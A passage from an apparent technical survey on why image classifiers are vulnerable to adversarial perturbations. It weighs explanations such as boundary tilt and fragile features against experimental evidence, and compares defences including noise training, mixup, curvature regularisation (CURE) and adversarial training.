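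| Linearity | Yes, if the networks learn similar weights | No |
| Tilted boundary | Yes, if the data determine the tilt | Only if the tilt also changes |
| Fragile features | Yes | Only if the network also uses other features |
| Sparse data | Partly, since networks fill the gaps differently | Yes, if the boundary also moves away |
| High-dimensional limit | Yes, for large enough perturbations | Only up to the limit |

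### Random noise

All six explanations are compatible with networks that tolerate random noise, so this tolerance is weak evidence for any of them. For a flat boundary it follows from the dimension alone. Let $m$ be the distance from an input to the boundary, $u$ the perpendicular direction, and $v$ a random direction, both of length 1. Moving the input a distance $t$ along $v$ brings it closer to the boundary by $t\,u^\top v$, so it reaches the boundary when

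$$t = \frac{m}{|u^\top v|},$$

moving backwards along $v$ if $u^\top v$ is negative. Now choose the axes so that $u$ is the first one, which makes $u^\top v$ the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The typical size of $u^\top v$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and

$$t \approx \sqrt{d}\,m.$$

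For a CIFAR-10 photograph with $d = 3{,}072$ and $m = 0.2$, the random-noise distance is about $55.4 \times 0.2$, or 11. A perturbation of length 0.2 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step, while one of length 11 changes it by about 51 steps. Even at length 11, only about 16 per cent of random perturbations cross the boundary.

A more informative test lets the adversary choose any perturbation within a random subspace. If the subspace has $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, then by the same reasoning the predicted distance is $\sqrt{d/k}\,m$. Fawzi and colleagues, in their work on random noise, checked this on 1,000 images for each of four network and dataset combinations, including a 19-layer ImageNet network. In subspaces with 1 per cent of the dimensions, the measured distance averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction.

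Small isolated pockets would not produce this result, because a random subspace of that size usually misses a round pocket unless the pocket's radius is about 200 times the gap between its surface and the image. The nearest wrong region must therefore usually be broad, which agrees with the distances Paiton and colleagues measured. The test can't distinguish a tilted boundary from one that relies on fragile features, because both can be flat near the image.

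### Attacks that transfer

If pockets in the decision boundary arise by accident in one network, attacks that exploit them should not fool another. But Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Explanations based on linearity, boundary tilt or features can all account for this transfer.

Crawford and colleagues repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that tests the feature explanation more directly. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained from scratch on these images classified 62.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, every image received the label of the next class in the list,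 so a network that learned from the visible object would always be wrong on test images. A network trained on this version still classified 33.4 per cent correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that also holds for real photographs.

Some adversarial perturbations contain hardly any features that generalise. Crawford and colleagues used a method they credit to Nakkiran (2019) to create perturbations that fooled one network but not a group of others with the same design. Training on these images with their new labels gave a test accuracy of 11.3 per cent for random labels and 7.8 per cent for next-class labels. These examples also look more like products of an irregular boundary. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, 86 per cent of them returned to their original class, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples stayed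 in the wrong one.

To find out how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. For 64 per cent of successful attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255, this fraction was below 0.1, meaning that the attack had hardly affected the other networks. At the usual limit of 8/255, the same was true of only 0.2 per cent.

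These shares describe only what the attack finds. An image with a network-specific weakness within 1/255 still has it within 8/255, but an attack allowed larger changes tends to follow the stronger signal that the networks share. All five networks also had the same design and training data, so their agreement could come partly from a shared implicit bias. The theory of two-layer networks predicts this kind of shared perturbation.

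If fragile features cause the vulnerability, a network that learns only from robust features should be robust. Tests of this prediction have raised a serious objection to the feature explanation. To build the training set, researchers adjust an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network responds to it internally as it does to a target image, then give the adjusted image the target's label. In Crawford and colleagues' rerun, ordinary training on the adjusted images gave 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for ordinary training on the original images. At 8/255, training on the adjusted images gave 2.0 per cent, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6 per cent.

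Some researchers concluded that robust features are not enough. Crawford and colleagues instead suggest that fragile features had survived in the adjusted images, because at 8/255 more than 90 per cent of the successful attacks on the new network also affected others trained in the same way. This interpretation defends the theory but makes it harder to test, since nobody has yet produced a training set that is clearly free of fragile features.

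### The distance between classes

If images of different classes were almost identical, no boundary could be robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table shows the smallest distances. They excluded three images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and an extremely noisy image. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, also contained a few duplicates and noisy images.

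| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Twice the usual perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

A robust classifier can exist if every distance is at least twice the perturbation limit, and all of these are. Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing one. For two classes whose inputs form the sets $\mathcal{X}^+$ and $\mathcal{X}^-$, at least $2r$ apart, the score is

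$$s(x) = \frac{\operatorname{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^-) - \operatorname{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^+)}{2r}.$$

At an input in $\mathcal{X}^+$, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. The score's Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$, so the boundary is at least $r$ away by the bound $|s(x)|/L$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, or 27 brightness steps, which is more than three times the usual limit.

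This is strong evidence that overlapping classes do not force the vulnerability of image classifiers, at least on these datasets. However, the construction assumes knowledge of every input in each class, and a training algorithm has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this difference can prevent an algorithm from learning a robust classifier. It describes a family of tasks in which the sign of one fragile coordinate always gives the label. The other coordinates are robust and also determine the label, but by a rule that varies from task to task. A classifier with 100 per cent robust accuracy exists for every task, and a simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100 per cent ordinary accuracy. Yet no algorithm achieves an average robust accuracy of 51 per cent, because the sample contains too little information about the robust rule.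 Whether photographs resemble these tasks is unknown.

The limit on robustness that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi derived also leaves most of the vulnerability unexplained. Using an image generator with 100 random inputs as a model of CIFAR-10, they calculated that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of images by perturbations of at most 10 per cent of the typical image's length. Perturbations of only about 0.02 per cent, more than 400 times below the limit, fooled two undefended networks on a quarter of images. After adversarial training the figure was 0.2 per cent, still 50 times below.

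Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also measured how much an adversary must change an image to fool a network when the altered image has to be one the generator can produce. For undefended networks, this distance was 20 to 30 times larger than without the restriction. After adversarial training, it was only about four times larger. Most of the easy attacks on undefended networks therefore create images that the generator would not produce, as the tilt and sparse-data explanations predict. The generator is imperfect, so some of these attacks may still change images in ways that real photographs vary. The paper also proves that a classifier can reduce the ratio between the two distances to at most two by replacing each input with the nearest image from the generator before classifying it.

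The wrong regions beside the data can be very thin. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treat the data as lying on a smooth surface and distinguish perturbations along the surface from perturbations perpendicular to it. They construct classifiers that make no errors and have no adversarial examples on the surface. The share of inputs vulnerable to a perpendicular perturbation tends to zero, yet the adversarial risk is 1. Thin needles of the wrong class standing close together on the surface would have this effect, because few inputs lie directly beneath a needle but every input has one nearby at an angle. The random-subspace measurements suggest that trained networks rarely have such an extremely irregular boundary, but the construction shows that checking only perpendicular directions could miss it.

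### Smoother models

Irregularity is enough to cause vulnerability. In the Gaussian setting, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi compare a flat boundary with a checkerboard of unit cells in alternating classes. In 100 dimensions, about 4 per cent of inputs lie within 0.05 of the flat boundary, while more than 99 per cent lie within 0.05 of the checkerboard's. It is harder to show that smoothing a trained network makes it more robust, and does so for the reason the irregularity account gives.

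Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on image datasets by estimating how fast the score changes near the data. Adversarial training and two related methods produced the smoothest scores and the most robust networks. All three train explicitly for stability near the data, which could change the score's slope and the boundary's position together, so the comparison shows only that smoothness and robustness are correlated.

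Crawford and colleagues came closer to separating the two by using sharpness-aware minimisation, which does not alter the images. It searches for network weights that keep the training loss low even when they are changed slightly. The table compares it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. "Network-specific" attacks are those that hardly affected the four other networks.

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, sharpness-aware | Network-specific attacks, ordinary | Network-specific attacks, sharpness-aware |
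|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of network-specific attacks at the two smallest limits, but the gain in accuracy had disappeared by 5/255. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that fools the network when the attack follows the gradients of the other four networks, which should exploit shared features. The perturbation's average $\ell_2$ length was 0.38 with either method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Smoothing of this kind seems to remove weaknesses specific to one network but leave the shared features as fragile as before.

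Crawford and colleagues infer that a sharp decision boundary is fundamental to the network-specific attacks. This inference goes beyond their measurements of the loss, which can rise steeply around an input because the score is steep, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Paknezhad and colleagues tested their sparse-data explanation by generating artificial points around the training images and penalising the slope of the network's output at both. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, this left the boundary relatively further from the data than penalising the slope only at the training images. The result supports the claim that the network's behaviour in empty regions matters, although the tilt explanation would also predict a larger distance.

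Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the internal geometry of networks by training them one layer at a time so that examples of the same class stayed closer together than examples of different classes. These networks withstood a one-step attack and random noise better than conventionally trained ones. Those are weak tests, because iterative attacks often succeed where a one-step attack fails. The networks were also small and fully connected.

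### Whether robustness needs a more complex boundary

Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which a simple boundary causes adversarial vulnerability, although the irregularity account implies that simpler boundaries should be safer. Their inputs lie in small discs centred on points of the plane with whole-number coordinates $(a, b)$, and the label depends on whether $a + b$ is even or odd. The data contain only discs centred at $(a, a)$, where the sum is even, and at $(a, a+1)$, where it is odd. The labels have no noise, and the discs form two parallel diagonal rows, so a straight line can separate the two classes.

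If the discs are tiny, the best straight line runs midway between the rows, at an $\ell_2$ distance of $1/(2\sqrt{2})$, about 0.35, from every centre. The parity rule rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number and checks whether the sum is even. Its boundary is a grid of squares, and every centre is 0.5 from the edge of its square. No classifier could do better at every centre, because the nearest centres of opposite classes are 1 apart. A perturbation from a centre must therefore be about 40 per cent larger to cross the more complicated boundary than to cross the straight line.

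The theorem proves only a small vulnerability for straight lines. Beyond a certain perturbation size, every straight line that fits the training data has an adversarial risk of at least 0.05 per cent, while the parity rule has none for perturbations up to a somewhat larger size. The example is more useful for showing that a boundary can look complicated without being hard to learn. Sanyal and colleagues compare the two kinds of classifier by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way, and find that it is one lower for parity rules than for straight lines.

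They looked for the same effect in networks. On two-dimensional data made of separate blobs, ordinary training produced much simpler boundaries and smaller margins than the nearest-neighbour rule. They also used CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes belong to broader groups. One 50-layer network learned the groups directly, while another learned all hundred classes and added up its scores within each group. The second network had a lower adversarial error on the groups at every perturbation size tested. This fits the idea that ordinary training draws boundaries that are too simple, since learning to separate the classes within a group requires extra boundaries. But the finer labels also give the network more information, which could improve robustness by itself.

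This seems to conflict with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images. The two are compatible if a robust boundary bends more overall, to stay away from each cluster of data, but the bends are further from the images. For example, the edges of the parity rule's squares are flat at the points closest to the data, and the corners are further away. Similarly, in Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi's analysis, the boundary that is flat in terms of the generator's inputs is as robust as possible but may be strongly curved in pixel space. A penalty that flattens the boundary everywhere could therefore prevent a network from learning the most robust classifier.

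### Causes and correlations

The best causal evidence for the irregularity account comes from experiments that changed only the training labels, which show that memorising wrong labels adds vulnerability. Sharpness-aware training provides weaker causal evidence that some network-specific weaknesses at very small perturbations depend on how smooth the trained model is. The evidence for curvature is so far only a correlation in adversarially trained networks. Varying a linear classifier's regularisation changes its tilt and its vulnerability, but nobody has isolated tilt this way in a deep network.

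The relabelling experiment shows that many perturbations contain real information about the classes, which explains why they transfer. It doesn't explain why the network gives that information so much weight. The tilt explanation can help, because a fragile feature may be a direction that predicts the class even though images vary little along it, and a boundary that relies on it will tilt towards the data. The two explanations differ when the direction predicts nothing, for example when a network uses it only to memorise noise. Sparse data could allow a tilt along either kind of direction, since a boundary could run close to some training images with few others there to raise its loss.

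For networks trained on mostly correct labels, the third premise is at best partly true. Small islands and other network-specific irregularities contribute to vulnerability to very small perturbations. At the usual perturbation limits, the evidence points more to a broad boundary in the wrong place, which networks trained on the same data tend to share.

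## Training on neighbourhoods and penalising slope or curvature

The fourth premise is that a different training objective removes the irregularity, and the vulnerability with it. ERM does not constrain the classifier between training examples, so the most direct change is to train on a neighbourhood of each example. A related approach keeps the original examples but adds a penalty on how fast the score or the loss changes around them. Both make networks smoother on average, but their gains in robustness to strong attacks range from none to most of what adversarial training achieved in 2018.

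### Vicinal risk

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replace each training input $x_i$ with a probability distribution $P_{x_i}$ around it and minimise the vicinal risk:

$$R_{\text{vic}}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \int \ell(s(x), y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

Every point in the neighbourhood keeps the label $y_i$. The neighbourhood might consist of shifted and rotated copies of an image, or of the image plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. When $\sigma = 0$, the vicinal risk equals the empirical risk.

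Even a very small neighbourhood can change which boundary is best. If the loss is the error count and the boundary is flat, a correctly classified input at distance $m$ from the boundary adds to the risk the probability that noise moves it across. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that probability is 2.3 per cent for $m = 1$ and 0.003 per cent for $m = 2$, so the nearest inputs account for almost all of the risk. Chapelle and colleagues cite a proof by Tong and Koller that, for separable data, the best flat boundary converges to the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. When $\sigma$ is exactly zero, every boundary without training errors is equally good.

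In practice, training draws a limited number of noisy copies, and the preference fades quickly with distance. Noise crosses a flat boundary $4\sigma$ away only about once in 30,000 draws, so training does little to move the boundary further away. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the noise is about $55\sigma$ long. An adversary could therefore cross that boundary with a perturbation about a fourteenth as long as noise that rarely changes the network's output.

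### Noise as a penalty on slope

For the squared loss, a Taylor expansion shows how noise changes the objective. Let $e = s(x) - y$ be the error at a training input, $g$ the gradient of the score there, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. With noise $\xi$ added to the input, the loss is approximately

$$\big(e + g^\top \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top H \xi\big)^2 \approx e^2 + 2e\,g^\top\xi + (g^\top \xi)^2 + e\,\xi^\top H \xi,$$

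where the right-hand side leaves out terms of third and higher order in $\xi$. The noise has mean zero, so the second term averages to zero. Its coordinates are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(s(x+\xi)-y)^2 \approx e^2 + \sigma^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma^2 e\,\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives in the coordinate directions. For example, take $s(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ with the label 0.5, and shift the input by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The average loss is 0.3001, and the formula gives $0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30$.

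Chapelle and colleagues point out that for a linear score this is ridge regression, because $H$ is zero and $g$ is the weight vector. For nonlinear scores, the second-derivative term can be negative. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that this term may then encourage strong curvature wherever predictions are too high or too low on average.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argues that this term becomes negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the best score at each input is close to the average label there, so positive and negative errors cancel. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, drop the term because $e$ is zero when the model interpolates. Both papers give the term at half its correct size, but this does not affect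 their conclusions. Dropping the term leaves $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, a penalty on the squared slope at the training inputs.

The penalty is weaker for classification. If $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, Bishop's result for the cross-entropy loss amounts to a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 p(1-p)\|g\|^2$ on the slope of the score. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so small noise barely penalises the slope once a network fits its training labels confidently.

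A penalty on slope at the training inputs also does not constrain the slope a short distance away. Rifai and colleagues give the example of a very narrow spike, which is flat at the tip and very steep just beside it. A network could therefore fit a mislabelled example with a flat-topped spike and incur no penalty. They suggest penalising the slope at noisy copies of the inputs, which also discourages large second derivatives. On unattacked MNIST images, a plain network had a test error of 1.82 per cent. Noise reduced it to 1.33 per cent, a slope penalty to 1.31, and the two together to 1.19.

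The best noise for ordinary accuracy may not be the best for robustness. Jacobsen and colleagues note that if data lie near a low-dimensional surface, Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to it and creates unlikely inputs. They restrict the noise to the surface, which improves predictions on strongly curved surfaces in three dimensions. To a close approximation, however, this noise penalises only the slope along the surface. It leaves the perpendicular slope unpenalised, and the tilted boundaries and thin sheets of the wrong class that could explain adversarial examples both depend on that slope.

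### Mixup

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed as an alternative to ERM, trains on weighted averages of two examples:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a two-pixel image (0.9, 0.1) shows a cat, with label (1, 0), and another, (0.3, 0.7), shows a dog, with label (0, 1). With $\lambda = 0.7$, the mixed image is (0.72, 0.28) and its label is (0.7, 0.3). Mixup draws $\lambda$ for each pair from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ERM.

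Mixup makes wrong labels much harder to memorise. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR-10 training set with half the labels randomised, where ERM had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. At the end of training, a network trained using mixup with $\alpha = 32$ still failed to reproduce 85.7 per cent of the corrupted labels. Its final test error was 12.7 per cent, against 44.6 for ERM. Since memorised labels add vulnerability, mixup should remove the vulnerability they cause, although these figures measure only ordinary accuracy. With the original labels, mixup also reduced the test error of the same 18-layer network from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent.

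Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, use a Taylor expansion to rewrite the mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus three penalties on first and second derivatives. The penalty on the squared slope is, apart from a weight that depends on the score, proportional to the average over pairs of training inputs of

$$\big(\nabla s(x_i)^\top (x_j - x_i)\big)^2.$$

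Mixup therefore restrains the slope only in directions that lead towards other training inputs. In the earlier example of the tilted boundary $x_1 + 20x_2 = 0$, the classes are centred at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in $x_2$. The tilt raises this average by only 4 per cent compared with the untilted score $x_1$, from 2 to 2.08, but it raises the corresponding penalty from Gaussian noise by a factor of 401. If the vulnerability of image classifiers comes from steep slopes in directions where images hardly vary, mixup does little to remove it.

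Zhang, Deng and colleagues nevertheless prove a robustness result for logistic regression. If the model classifies every training example correctly, then to second order the mixup loss is at least as large as the loss under $\ell_2$ attacks of a certain size, so a low mixup loss implies a low loss under those attacks. For each training input $x_i$, the size is at most $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\,\|x_i\|\,|\cos(\theta, x_i)|$, where $\theta$ is the weight vector and the expectation uses a modified distribution of $\lambda$. But $\|x_i\|\,|\cos(\theta,x_i)|$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the boundary, and $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ is one third for $\alpha = 1$ and below one half for every $\alpha$. The theorem therefore covers only attacks that move an input less than halfway to the boundary, which cannot change a prediction.

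*GenLabel* (2022) tightens this bound for logistic regression by relabelling each mixed point with the help of a generative model, so that its loss lies closer to the adversarial loss than mixup's does. It does not extend the bound to iterative attacks on deep networks. In experiments, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that mixup raises accuracy on SVHN under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. They claim robustness only against small attacks of this kind and leave iterative attacks as an open question, so their results are weak evidence that mixup moves the boundary away from the data.

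### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Noise and mixup change the average loss near the data, whereas an adversary chooses the worst point. A first-order expansion turns this worst case into a penalty too. Let $g$ now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss rises by about $g^\top\delta$. As for a linear score, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation changes every coordinate by $r$ in the harmful direction, $\delta_i = r\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, and raises the loss by $r\|g\|_1$. In general,

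$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + r\,\|g\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and the $\ell_2$ norm for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, use this formula to connect several defences. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the maximising $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign attack, so training against that attack is the same, to first order, as penalising $\|g\|_1$. They say the ordinary loss orients the boundary and the gradient penalty smooths the classifier. Jacobian penalties are similar but act on the gradients of all the class outputs instead of the gradient of the loss.

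The first-order approximation can fail within the perturbation sizes used in attacks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0 per cent under a one-step attack and 0.2 per cent under a 20-step attack, so following only the initial gradient fails to find many adversarial examples. After further training on adversarial examples, the two accuracies were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent, which suggests that the loss had become much closer to linear.

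The loss can have a small gradient at an input close to the boundary. Suppose the logistic loss uses a score equal to 10 times the distance to the boundary, and a correctly classified input is 0.1 away. The slope of the loss is then about 2.7. Multiplying the score by 10 reduces the slope to 0.0045 and leaves the boundary in place. Training can therefore lower a gradient penalty by raising confidence at the training inputs, which has the same effect as gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raise this concern, and wrote in 2018 that earlier gradient penalties either had not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested extensively.

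### Penalising curvature

Their own method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds a penalty on how fast the gradient of the loss changes. This is the curvature of the loss as a function of the input, which differs from the curvature of the decision boundary. Let $c$ be the increase in loss needed to change the prediction at $x$, and let $\nu > 0$ be the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, again written $H$. Moving the input a distance $a$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|a + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu a^2$ if a quadratic approximation holds. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $a$ gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest successful $\ell_2$ perturbation:

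$$\|\delta^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the bound is 0.41 for $\nu = 1$ and 0.09 for $\nu = 100$. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the bound approaches $c/\|g\|$, which is 0.5 here. This limit shrinks as the slope $\|g\|$ grows, so an input is still vulnerable under a perfectly linear loss if the slope is steep.

CURE builds its penalty in four steps.

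1. The starting point is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which is zero only if the loss has no curvature at $x$. This sum equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$.
2. Computing all of $H$ would take 3,072 by 3,072 second derivatives for each CIFAR-10 image. CURE instead approximates $Hz$ by comparing two gradients, $(\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x))/h$, for a fixed step $h$.
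3. Random directions would mostly miss the curvature, because only a few eigenvalues are large. If one direction has curvature 100 and the rest have none, the average curvature in a random direction is only 0.03. CURE therefore uses the single direction $z = \operatorname{sign}(g)/\|\operatorname{sign}(g)\|$, which the gradient's alignment with the most curved direction makes a good choice. The average cosine between those two was 0.43 in an ordinary network, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors.
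4. Training minimises the loss plus $\gamma\,\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied this objective to conventionally trained networks for 20 more passes through the data, increasing $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The scale of this step is unclear. The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, which would make the step less than 0.03 brightness levels per pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step would be equivalent to about 7 brightness levels, which better fits their stated aim of measuring changes across a neighbourhood.

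The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 18-layer, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide 28-layer, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide 28-layer, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On the wide network, a 100-step attack lowered CURE's accuracy only to 41.1 per cent, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5 per cent. Severe gradient masking is therefore unlikely, although these tests predate AutoAttack and all the accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

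CURE penalises curvature and never trains on the loss at attacked images, so it is better evidence about smoothness than a comparison of networks with and without adversarial training. Making the loss more linear improved robustness, which counts against the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The experiment does not fully support Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conclusion that reduced curvature drives the success of adversarial training. The penalty compares gradients at an image and at a point in the direction of a one-step attack, so it may also reduce the slope of the loss or move the boundary directly.

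The cost was 11.5 to 13.7 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves that such a cost is unavoidable if no accurate predictor is smooth. For regression with half the squared error as the loss,

$$R(s) + R_r(s) \ge \frac{1}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}|s(X+\delta)-s(X)|^2,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk and $R_r$ the risk under attack. If an attack can change the score by a squared amount of 0.6 on average, the two risks add up to at least 0.1. A smoothness penalty can lower the right-hand side only by selecting another predictor, which may be less accurate. For images, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest that smooth and accurate classifiers exist at the usual perturbation limits. CURE's loss of accuracy is thus more likely to come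 from the limits of the data and the training method.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Some researchers argue that worst-case robustness is too strict, because many applications need only a low probability of failure under random disturbances. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a randomly perturbed input keeps the correct prediction:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, r) = P_\delta\{f(x+\delta) = y\}, \qquad \|\delta\| \le r.$$

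*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 networks and seven datasets. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from an $\ell_\infty$ ball. A radius of 0.03 is about eight brightness steps. "Worst random cases" means drawing many random perturbations of each image and training on those with the highest losses.

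| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 20-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | about 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Worst random cases | 89.91% | 33.45% | about 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 49.46% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

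Training with noise almost eliminates errors under small random noise but gives no protection against an adversary. For 94.9 per cent of the images that the noise-trained network classifies correctly, at least 99 per cent of random perturbations at 0.03 are harmless, yet AutoAttack finds a harmful one for almost every image. A nearby flat boundary would produce this pattern. Uniform noise of radius 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017 in each coordinate, so it crosses a boundary 0.05 away only about 0.2 per cent of the time if the direction perpendicular to the boundary involves many pixels. An adversary can cover that distance by changing each pixel value by about a quarter of a brightness step.

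The network trained on the worst random cases keeps a third of its accuracy under projected gradient descent but none under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the gap between class scores instead of the training loss. The apparent robustness to projected gradient descent therefore probably comes from gradient masking. Sampling also makes this method slow, at 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 3 for noise training and 30 for adversarial training.

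Zhang, Wang and colleagues find that adversarial training usually gives the highest probabilistic robustness, and suggest that separate methods for this goal may have limited practical value. One hybrid method aims for both adversarial and probabilistic robustness. It looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples and trains on it. It reached 86.35 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 44.01 per cent under AutoAttack, but took 160 seconds per pass.

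*PRBench* averages probabilistic robustness only over images that the network already classifies correctly, and this choice affects the ranking. Multiplying this average by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all test images that stay correct under noise. At a radius of 0.03, this share is 93.3 per cent for noise training and 83.5 per cent for adversarial training, which reverses their order. At 0.12, it is 66.4 per cent for noise training and 79.5 per cent for adversarial training. Noise training therefore works better against small random disturbances, while adversarial training works better once the noise is much larger than the noise used in training.

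## Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training input with the largest loss an attack can find within distance $r$. If we count errors instead of using a smooth loss, this objective is the ordinary error rate plus a penalty for placing the decision boundary close to the data. The penalty removes small islands and can explain some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. In practice, training computes the penalty only from the training examples.

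### The objective and one training step

With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \;\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le r} \ell(s_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, credit Madry and colleagues with the first attempt to solve this problem iteratively, using projected gradient descent for the inner maximum. One training step works as follows.

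1. Take a batch of training images and choose a starting point within $r$ of each, usually at random.
2. Run projected gradient descent for several steps, often about ten, to find a nearby image with a high loss.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute how their average loss changes with the network's parameters.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the attacked images, because the boundary has moved.

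With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

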